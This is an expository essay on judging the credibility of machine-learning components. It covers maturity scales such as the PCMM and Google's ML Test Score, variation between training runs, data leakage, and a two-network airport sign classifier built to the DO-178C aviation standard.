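Numerical error is an exception because it must be small for a comparison with an experiment to be meaningful. The comparison is supposed to test the physics in the model. If the computer has solved the equations badly, the difference between prediction and measurement combines errors in the physics with numerical errors, and nobody can tell how much comes from each. For the same reason, neither validation nor uncertainty quantification can score more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. The worked example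 has a 0 for solution verification, so its validation score could not exceed 2 however good the experiments were.

The descriptors for code verification describe only activities. Level 3 requires the team to test all important algorithms against exact or highly accurate solutions, but does not mention passing. An assessor would probably, and sensibly, refuse level 3 to a program that failed most of these tests, but that would be the assessor's own judgement.

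The content descriptors are harder to classify as process or product evidence, because they concern the product but don't describe its behaviour. A model that includes every bolt and uses physical laws throughout is more likely to predict well under new conditions than a formula fitted to old data, but it can still be wrong. The authors "flatly reject" the idea that more detailed physics necessarily makes a simulation more predictive.

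### A surrogate with a large error

A *surrogate* is a fast approximate model that engineers use in place of a slow simulation. Many surrogates are neural networks trained on the simulation's outputs, which makes them learned components. Suppose a team trains such a network to predict the peak temperature inside a sealed electronics box during a fuel fire. The simulation takes a day for each fire, and the network takes a fraction of a second. The prediction must be within 20 °C of the true temperature.

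The team tests the network thoroughly. On simulated fires kept out of training, it differs from the parent simulation by 2 °C on average. The team then records the network's predictions for 40 real boxes before burning them, and also runs experiments on individual parts. The thermometers are accurate to 3 °C. In the 40 fires, the network is wrong by 90 °C on average because the parent simulation leaves out one way the box's insulation breaks down. An independent panel reviews the work and confirms the 90 °C average error.

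This surrogate can earn level 3 for validation because the team measured the error in the important output under relevant conditions, characterised the experiments well and submitted to independent review. It can also earn level 3 for code verification, and for uncertainty quantification if the uncertainty study was comprehensive, even if the predictions turn out to be very uncertain. The assessor has to interpret what solution verification means here, because the network does not solve equations when it predicts. If the assessor treats the 2 °C difference from the parent simulation as the numerical error, that error is small enough for level 3.

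The two low scores are for the network's content. It contains only fitted numbers, so an assessor would probably give it 0 for physics. Its inputs might be just the size of the fire and the thickness of the walls, in which case it would also get 0 for geometry. The full set of scores is [0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3]. The scores would stay the same if the team corrected the parent simulation, retrained the network and reduced the average error to 8 °C.

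The answer changes if the parent simulation is accurate and the 90 °C error comes from training the network to copy it. An assessor could then call the numerical error large and give solution verification a 0, which limits validation to 2. A more generous assessor could give a 1 because the team had estimated the error, and validation could stay at 3. So a large error can lower the scores, but only if the assessor attributes it to the calculation rather than to the physics.

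The 90 °C figure is the useful one for a reviewer judging whether the surrogate is adequate. The validation score affects how much the reviewer should believe that figure, and here it makes an unfavourable result more credible. As evidence of adequacy, the score by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1 if good and bad surrogates are equally likely to earn it. The true ratio may be higher, since teams that measure their errors carefully have a chance to correct them, but Oberkampf and colleagues give no data for calculating it.

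### Adapting the scale to learned models

In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) revised the PCMM's elements for machine learning at Sandia. Geometry becomes data representation, because a learned model can only be as credible as its training data. Physics becomes domain awareness, which covers the knowledge of the field that the model should be consistent with. Explainability is a new element. Validation and uncertainty quantification carry over most easily.

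Code and solution verification are much harder to transfer to machine learning. In a simulation, verification means checking that the software solves the equations correctly, but a learned model does not start from equations. A theorem guarantees that some neural network can approximate almost any continuous function as closely as desired, but Acquesta points out that this is not enough in practice, because training can get stuck on a poor solution. The original scale required good results only for numerical error, which has no clear equivalent in a learned model.

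The new elements grade different things. Data representation grades content, namely whether the data cover the relevant cases. Domain awareness is also content if the designers build a physical law into the network, but measured behaviour if they test whether the outputs obey the law. Explainability assesses the component less directly. *A framework for evaluating the maturity level of machine learning explanations* (2024) proposes maturity requirements for explanations used in high-consequence decisions, on the grounds that these explanations have to be accurate and meaningful. Testing an explanation's accuracy produces product evidence about the explanation, but an accurate explanation of the fire surrogate could still show how it arrives at a temperature that is wrong by 90 °C.

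A real surrogate had a milder form of the same problem. Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, trained a neural network to predict the lift and drag of a standard wing section at various angles to the airflow, and assessed it with Acquesta's version of the PCMM. They repeatedly split the simulated data into training and test portions, and the average test error was on the order of 0.0001 for both lift and drag coefficients. However, the network's error relative to experiments was moderate, and most of it came from the parent simulation.

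The assessment used both process and product evidence. As process evidence, the team wrote a datasheet recording where the training data came from and what their limits were. To estimate numerical uncertainty, they measured how much the predictions varied when they retrained the network. The most important product evidence came from the comparison with experiments, which was part of validation, the element that needed the least adaptation.

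More recent work has focused more on general good practice than on new scores. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) offer 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, which they hope will start a discussion that leads to agreed standards. Most of them concern how modellers should work, so following them produces process evidence. Their advice to validate a model against requirements specific to its purpose goes further, because it involves measuring the model's error and judging whether the model is adequate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, a 2025 review, describes a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that promotes standards for assessing and quantifying the credibility of machine-learning algorithms. Quantifying credibility could include measuring behaviour, but a standard procedure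 for measuring error does not determine how much error is acceptable.

The original PCMM is also still used as a reference point. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) presents it as a way to evaluate the maturity "of a simulation model" and quickly find the model's strengths and weaknesses. Oberkampf and colleagues were careful to write about the maturity of a modelling effort. The newer wording makes the score sound like a property of the model, although it does not equate maturity with accuracy.

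### Google's ML Test Score

Google's scale is for products such as systems that predict which advertisements people will click. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests, seven in each of four sections. The data section includes checks that inputs have plausible values and that the code preparing them works. The model section includes checks that quality is sufficient for every important group of users. The infrastructure section includes a check that engineers can quickly return to an earlier version, and the monitoring section covers what happens after release.

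For each test, a team gets half a point for running it by hand and documenting and sharing the results, or a full point for having a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The rubric treats all four sections as important, so the final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

| Section | Automated tests | Manual tests | Tests not run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
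| Model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

The section average is about 4.4, but the team's score is 2.5, which Breck and colleagues describe as "reasonably tested". More work on data, models or infrastructure would not change the score, but automating two of the team's manual monitoring tests would raise it to 3.5. Scores above 3 and up to 5 indicate strong automated testing and monitoring, "appropriate for mission-critical systems", and scores above 5 are exceptional.

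Each test is written as a statement that should be true, such as "model quality is sufficient on important data slices". Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix the system if a statement is false. But teams earn points for running a test, and the scoring rule does not mention passing. On a literal reading of the rule, a team that automated all 28 tests would score 7 even if several of them kept failing.

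The fire surrogate could score well on this scale too. One infrastructure test requires an automatic check that blocks a new model if its quality is too low. If the check used simulated fires kept out of training, the surrogate would pass with an error of 2 °C. Another test compares results measured before release with results in real use. The surrogate's results don't match, but the team would still earn the point for finding the mismatch.

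A team could even skip the most direct checks of prediction quality and still get a score that counts as exceptional. These three tests cover sufficient quality for important groups, quality before release and loss of quality after release. Each is in a different section, so skipping all three would lower three section totals by one point each. If every other test were automated, the section totals would be 7, 6, 6 and 6, and the final score would be 6.

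The scale can still serve the purposes Breck and colleagues give it, which are to measure readiness for production and encourage good habits. They do not equate the score with accuracy. But their phrase "appropriate for mission-critical systems" comes close to a judgement of adequacy, and the score is calculated without considering any system's requirements. They calibrated the descriptions against several Google systems and found that the scores broadly matched other qualitative impressions. Comparing the scores with failure rates would have given reviewers the likelihood ratio they need.

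### Planning and finding gaps

Maturity scores are easiest to justify when teams use them to decide what to do next. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, and none of the 28 tests was in place at more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised it could not tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. A speech team had concluded that its system could not be biased because it only received "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered the question and would address it.

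Models often receive their inputs through one piece of code during training and another in use, and the interviews showed that small differences between the two had caused problems for many teams across the company. The authors considered the test for such differences perhaps the most important of the 28, but it was among the least common. They suggested building it into shared software so that many teams could benefit at once.

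Sandia's engineers defend the PCMM in similar terms. Hills and colleagues say its two main goals are to communicate what a simulation can do and to help plan further work. In *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau (2015) say they have come to see it more as a tool for communication and planning than for assessment. They describe a project to predict when the impact of a punch would fracture a metal plate. The project aimed for level 2 on every element, and the scores showed that solution verification and validation needed more attention.

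The weak link between the scores and accuracy matters much less for planning. A 0 for solution verification is a good reason to estimate the numerical error, whether or not the predictions are right. A 3 for validation means somebody has measured the prediction error, so a decision-maker can ask for the figure and compare it with the requirement.

The PCMM has had difficulties even as a planning tool. Oberkampf and colleagues want the scoring done by people with detailed knowledge of the project, who will often have worked on it. Hills and colleagues found that assessments differed considerably in approach and rigour from team to team, and that many seemed to have little effect. A 2 from one team might therefore represent more work than a 2 from another. Rider and colleagues note that money, time or technical limits often make a target unreachable. The people involved may then agree to lower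 the target, which closes the gap without the missing work being done.

Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining the six scores into a single number, though managers tend to want one. They compare averaging the scores to estimating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. If managers insist on a summary, Oberkampf and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest, average and highest scores together. For the fire surrogate these are 0, 2 and 3. They don't measure how far its predictions were from the measured temperatures, so managers would still have to ask about that.

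## Repeated training runs: the same process, different behaviour

McDermid's question about software levels is hard to settle by experiment, but with learned components a team can directly test how far a process determines behaviour. The team can train the same kind of model many times with the same data and code, changing only the *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed typically sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

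If all the training runs behave alike, the process has fixed the behaviour, at least as far as it was measured. If they differ, a reviewer cannot tell from the development record whether the product contains a model from one of the better runs or one of the worse ones, because the labelling instructions, the data review and the maturity score are the same for every run. Their likelihood ratio for distinguishing the best run from the worst is therefore 1.

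### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language model from Google, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence made a second one true, made it false or left the matter open. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

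On 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. A reviewer who saw only these results could reasonably have treated the models as interchangeable.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence must be true if all its words appear in the sentence before it. A model that did this would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would have scored 50% on HANS. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On another type of pair, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

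Even the best of these scores is poor. If the requirement had been 90% on swapped subjects and objects, all 100 models would have failed it, and the seed would only have determined by how much. The process did determine some of the behaviour. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, sometimes because they all failed. For example, when the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the second was "The student stopped the doctor", no model scored above 4%.

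### Why the data leave room for different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently under other conditions.

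Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but not β or D. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. In the standard equations, however, infections peak at about 3% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

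A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. Judging a pair by its grammar or by its shared words gave mostly correct answers on BERT's training examples, so the examples did not determine which approach a model would learn. McCoy and colleagues suggest picturing training error as a landscape with many low points. Training moves downhill, and the starting weights and the order of the examples affect which low point it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the relatively successful models and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of this landscape. The scores on HANS therefore reflected a real difference between the models.

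Some faults appear in every run because they improve accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict cancer in that dataset, so an accurate model was likely to use them whatever its seed, and retraining would not have exposed the fault.

### Image and medical models

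D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models that name the object in a photograph. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

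| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50 on pixelated images and BiT on images with changed contrast, accuracy varied between runs about 20 times as much as it did on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted images, so a team that kept the run with the best ordinary score would not reliably have kept the most robust one. Still, the standard deviation was about two percentage points, which is small compared with the spread among the BERT models. A buyer would have learned far more from the average drop in accuracy, which a single run would have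 shown.

The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but the small sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on four skin types. The variation looked systematic for only one of the four (p = 0.03), and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

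### Runs of current models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by today's standards, and larger models tend to be more consistent across runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. After a period of divergence, the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten full training runs at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions.

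Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that repeated training runs gave consistent results in some setups but not others, even within one model family. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, with random weights and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the version with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing, so an average score would have described neither. The 1.5-billion version consistently reached the guessing level or better. The smaller version also did so when the training process was improved by raising the share of exam questions above 20%, which gave it more examples of the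 required behaviour.

Experiments on later stages of training also give mixed results. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent solved between 68.0% and 69.2% of familiar kinds of task, and between 47% and 49% of unfamiliar kinds. All three runs started from the same partly trained model. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, compares two training objectives with three runs each. For one objective, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its direction depended on the seed. Results varied more between runs than between objectives, so if a team had trained only one model per objective, chance could have determined which objective looked better.

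*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining with a new seed caused about twice as much variation as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that training with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, generally made a model's political preferences less sensitive to the seed.

Small tests can exaggerate these differences or hide them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated figure for an unlimited supply of test cases was only 0.21. Most of the apparent variation came from which cases happened to be in the test set. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so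 nearly all of its variation was real. (Here the larger model was the less stable one.)

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares control models for a cheap robot arm. For one model, SmolVLA, the random seed affected whether the arm started moving at all. For another, π0.5, the tests detected no difference between runs. But each block of tests had only ten attempts, so two blocks had to differ by about six successes before chance became an unlikely explanation.

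The seed can also change predictions for individual cases when average accuracy hardly changes. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each combination of five medical image collections and four network designs, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The models disagreed on 1.2% of test images in the most stable combination, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound collection had only 546 training images, so it is probably an extreme case. The main statistical test detected no differences in accuracy between models in the same combination, except for two models. That test is conservative, and a more sensitive one, which compares answers image by image, often detected a difference between the best model and many others.

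Most of these experiments repeat only the last stage of training or use fairly small models because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, training a large model many times is too expensive. Some safety research also lacks repeated runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how eight models pick up harmful behaviour from 13 training datasets, with one run per combination, and acknowledges that its error estimates do not fully cover variation between runs. Little is therefore known about how much the largest models would vary if a developer repeated their whole training.

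### When a faulty process spoils the test

Product evidence has its own weakness, because a mistake in the process can make a good test result worthless. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test data reaches training, or when some other flaw in the data gives a model an advantage it will not have in use. Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers film a man crossing a street and divide the video frames at random between the training and test sets. The test set then contains frames almost identical to those used in training. The test report can accurately record zero misses even if the detector is only matching the man's coat and the shop behind him.

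Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage errors into eight types. Some researchers have no separate test set, or have the same records in both the training and test sets. Others give the model an input that reveals the answer, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also count test sets that do not represent the population the researchers make claims about, which is a broader definition of leakage than most.

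Twenty-two reviews from 17 scientific fields together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals do not measure how common leakage is overall, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. They also concern scientific papers rather than products, whose developers have an extra chance to notice leakage when they try out a model on a small scale.

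Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. They found 12 papers that used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and only those four contained leakage.

In one of the four papers, by Wang, the complex model led by 0.14 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Wang had incorrectly reused a dataset in which other researchers had filled in missing values. Software usually estimates these values from patterns in the rest of the data, so filling them in before separating the test set can pass information between the training and test sets. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error, the lead fell to 0.01. In the other three papers,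 the complex models' lead disappeared after correction. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, because the evidence was in the code and data.

### What leakage does to 300 clean tests

In the earlier invented example, a run of 300 cases without a failure had a likelihood ratio of about 318 in favour of an adequate model. That calculation assumed a valid test. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of leakage so severe that any model would pass, and a 90% chance that the test is sound. An adequate model passes a sound test with probability 0.741, and an inadequate one with probability 0.0023. The overall probabilities of a clean run are

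adequate: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.741 ≈ 0.767

inadequate: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.102

and the ratio is 0.767/0.102 ≈ 7.5. A reviewer who starts at even odds now reaches 88% confidence instead of 99.7%. The adequate model's chance of passing has hardly changed, but the inadequate model's has risen more than fortyfold, almost entirely because of leakage.

More test cases from the same source would not solve the problem. With a 10% chance of leakage, an inadequate model always has at least a 10% chance of a clean run, so the ratio can never exceed 10. More cases can even lower it. An adequate model that fails once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 sound cases without a failure, so a report of 3,000 clean cases makes leakage a more likely explanation and reduces the ratio to about 1.4.

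Checking the process helps. The developers could show that they assigned each street entirely to training or testing, searched for duplicate images, and kept the test set away from the people who trained the detector. The next table shows how the ratio for 300 clean cases changes as such checks make leakage less likely.

| Chance of leakage | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
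| 10% | 7.5 | 88% |
| 5% | 14 | 94% |
| 1% | 60 | 98% |
| 0% | 318 | 99.7% |

None of these checks measures how well the detector finds pedestrians, yet lowering the chance of leakage from 10% to 1% makes the same test result eight times as strong. Habli and Kelly gave this supporting role to evidence about who ran a test and on what code. But process evidence cannot replace the result, and no record of data handling could make up for a detector missing 20 of the 300 pedestrians.

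Kapoor and Narayanan propose a *model info sheet*, in which researchers answer 21 questions to argue that their results are free of leakage. In their own trial, the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that readers cannot verify the answers without the code and data, and that incorrect answers could give false assurance.

### Making repeated runs part of the process

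A defender of process evidence could reply that the BERT experiment shows only that the process was incomplete. A stricter process could require developers to train several models, test each under difficult conditions and use them together. Parts of such a process already exist. D'Amour and colleagues note that some medical reporting standards require tests on data that differ from the training data. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has run a research project on how to show that a learned component generalises and that its learning algorithm is robust. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* proposes development activities that certifiers could require, but leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

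The reply is a strong one, because repeated runs can show how often a process produces a bad model. If 50 independently seeded models all pass a reliable test, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound gives a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the share of runs that would fail. That gives a reviewer a quantitative reason to trust the next model from the same process. With only three runs, as in several of the 2026 experiments, the limit is 63%. Three similar scores are reassuring if results vary smoothly, but much less so if results can split into two groups, as they did for the small Qwen model.

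This evidence is strong because of the 50 test results, not because the team recorded training 50 models. If the developers later retrain the detector on new data, they change the process, and the old limit may no longer apply. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as evidence about one trained model, not about the training method. The configuration record must therefore identify the exact weights that the team tested and installed, because the same data and code could have produced different ones.

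Combining several models into an *ensemble* can reduce the influence of any one seed. Lockfisch and colleagues formed ensembles of two, five and ten models that answered only when all members agreed, and otherwise left the case to a human expert. In most of their comparisons the answers became more stable, and accuracy improved on the cases the ensembles did answer. But agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. Some chest X-rays misled the models in the same way. The 100 BERT models were either all right or all wrong on most of the standard test pairs, and they were all wrong on 526 of them, although some of those pairs may have been mislabelled.

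The rule for handling disagreement also has to suit the product. A hospital can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but when a car is approaching a pedestrian, there is no time for human review. If all ten detectors had to agree before the car braked, one detector's miss would prevent braking. If any one of them could trigger the brakes, the car would fail to detect fewer pedestrians but would brake unnecessarily more often.

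## An airport sign classifier built to an aviation software standard

Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and their colleagues tried to fit a learned component into DO-178C, the aviation software standard, using a pair of networks that had to agree. Their system finds airport signs in pictures from an aircraft's camera and identifies the type of each sign. They planned three versions and have built the first two. The first only informs the pilots, so a failure would have minor effects and the software level is D. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval, which makes it level C. The third would support fully autonomous taxiing at level B or A.

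### A trained network as a set of requirements

Developers who follow DO-178C refine high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do, into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) proposed treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. A trained network is a long series of simple calculations with all the numbers filled in, so a programmer can turn it directly into code. Training takes place before the software work begins, and the high-level requirements remain ordinary text. The idea comes from a supplement to DO-178C that covers software engineers design as executable models.

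Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a level D network can meet every objective of the standard that applies to it. The objectives a network cannot meet concern low-level requirements, and they do not apply at level D. Nobody can trace a particular weight to the requirement it serves, check by reading the weights that they are accurate and consistent, or show that tests cover every requirement the network expresses. The objectives that remain at level D include testing the finished program against the high-level requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

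The result depends on how the team classifies the network under the standard. Its weights could plausibly count as a parameter file, which DO-178C defines as a file that changes a program's behaviour without changing its code. However, even at level D, one objective requires such a file to be correct and complete, so the team would have to verify all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues considered this impossible for a large network and ruled out the category. The objective would not apply if the weights were classified as low-level requirements.

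Level D software has fewer objectives to meet because its failures do little harm. Its exemption from the other objectives is not evidence that an untraceable network behaves correctly, so a reviewer has to rely on the tests.

### Full code coverage from one image

Level C adds the objective of running every statement in the code during testing. In conventional software, a statement that no test has reached may contain a fault or an unintended function. If a program has a separate routine for signs in fog and no test includes fog, the testers will find that those lines never ran.

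A network usually has no such routine. Its code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and repeats this layer by layer, so it runs the same lines for a completely black image as for a sign in fog. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the developers of DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, who reached 100% code coverage with one randomly chosen input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, likewise write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can be enough for full coverage.

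Excellent and useless networks both get full coverage, so the figure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help tell them apart. An applicant could still meet the objective as worded with one picture. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the coverage objectives were achievable, but considered them unrepresentative for networks and called for additional checks. When they later reached level C, they based their case on the system's design rather than claiming coverage from a token test.

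### Two networks and a monitor

For the level C version, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, ran two networks in parallel and added a monitor that compares their outputs. Each network needs only level D development, while the whole system is level C. They reason that the two networks will probably not make the same mistake, so the monitor can block the output when one of them is wrong. Aviation engineers already use this kind of redundancy in conventional systems.

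The team made the networks as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

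Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the study tested the networks only as models on development computers.

The monitor first checks that both networks have reported the same type of sign. It then compares the boxes they have drawn around it, using the measure

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

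If the overlap is at least 0.32, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. This threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size count as agreeing even when one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, which gives an overlap of 0.33.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system's availability above 95%, which means that the monitor should block fewer than 5% of outputs. They measured the overlaps on test images and fitted a curve with a mean of 0.66. About 2% of that curve lies below the threshold, so the target leaves some room for disagreements about the type of sign. (They give the standard deviation as 0.54, but their fitted curve has one of 0.15.)

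Availability measures how often the system gives an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A higher threshold would block more wrong answers and more right ones. The study does not report how many wrong answers get through at each threshold, which a reviewer would need to know to judge the trade-off. Blocking an answer also creates a risk, because a system that should stop an aircraft at a holding position gives no warning while its output is invalid. And if both networks miss the sign, the monitor has no disagreement to detect.

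### How the team met 23 objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds to those for level D. They left out planning, quality assurance and other activities that machine learning hardly affects. By their count, they met 14 objectives directly, covered four by working on the network instead of the installed code, and justified five by the two-network design. Their explanations for each objective allow a finer breakdown:

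| Basis for the objective | Objectives |
|---|---|
| The trained network exists and serves as the software design | 1 |
| Peer review of requirements, networks, test procedures or test results | 7 |
| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| A check that the test data cover the data requirements | 1 |
| Work on the network in place of the installed code | 4 |
| Two different networks and a monitor | 4 |
| Conventional analysis that the study left out | 1 |

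The last row, on how parts of the code exchange data and control, is one of the five they count as justified by the design. Their explanation does not mention the two networks. They say that traditional methods can achieve the objective and that the work is outside the study.

Five objectives depend on how the networks performed in tests. One is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, which here means that the trained network does what the written requirements specify. A network that failed its tests could not meet this objective. On Google's ML Test Score, by contrast, a team can earn a point for a test that fails. So the compliance count includes some product evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how demanding the networks' tests were.

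The four objectives that rest on the two-network design include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and showing that tests cover the low-level requirements. Adding a second network is meant to reduce the harm from any faults that the missing analysis would have found, but it does not make the first network traceable. The design's value therefore depends on how well it catches errors.

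The study's stated purpose is to illustrate how developers could address the certification problems of networks in medium-criticality applications. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that machine-learning systems can attain level C, but they do not claim that this classifier is ready to fly or that a regulator has approved it. They leave robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to future work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the result in the same limited way, as evidence that such systems are compatible with conventional development processes up to level C. The subtitle of Dmitriev and colleagues' paper calls the classifier "certifiable", so a reader who saw only that might expect more evidence about how it behaves.

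### What the tests measured

The main behavioural result is the second network's average precision of 100% on its test set. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the network reports. Average precision usually takes both into account, so 100% would mean that the network found every sign. But Dmitriev and colleagues also say they chose the settings that gave the required precision and the highest possible recall, and they don't state what that recall was. If the 100% refers to precision alone, the network may have missed some signs, which is more dangerous than reporting false ones when the network is used for a holding-position warning.

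The result is for the second network, but the monitor passes on the first network's output. The paper does not report a precision score for the first network or an error rate for the whole system.

It also does not give the size of the test set. It includes a table linking 552 images to the data requirements, but does not specify which simulator produced them or how many were for testing. If all 552 were independent test images and the network made no errors on them, the 3/n bound would put its error rate below 0.54%, or about one sign in 184, with 95% confidence. If only a fifth were test images, the bound would be 2.7%, or one in 37. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 images without an error.

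The images are probably less informative than their number suggests, since many could show the same few signs from slightly different positions. The data requirements list three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four types of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. These make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so 552 images can include at most 43% of them. The table counts images for each condition separately, so it doesn't show which combinations are missing. Only 48 images show snow, and the four weather labels add up to 480, which apparently leaves 72 images without one.

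The overlap measurements provide a little more evidence. The second network had trained on images from X-Plane, but the team measured overlap on images from FlightGear. The average overlap of 0.66 suggests that this network can often locate signs in images from an unfamiliar simulator.

Both simulators may still differ from a real airport in similar ways. The study did not include the camera or the software that prepares its pictures, so it could not test the effect of a dirty lens or a faulty sensor. Artificial signs may also lack the dirt, damage and glare of real ones. The requirements do not cover night, and three airports cannot represent every layout a pilot might meet.

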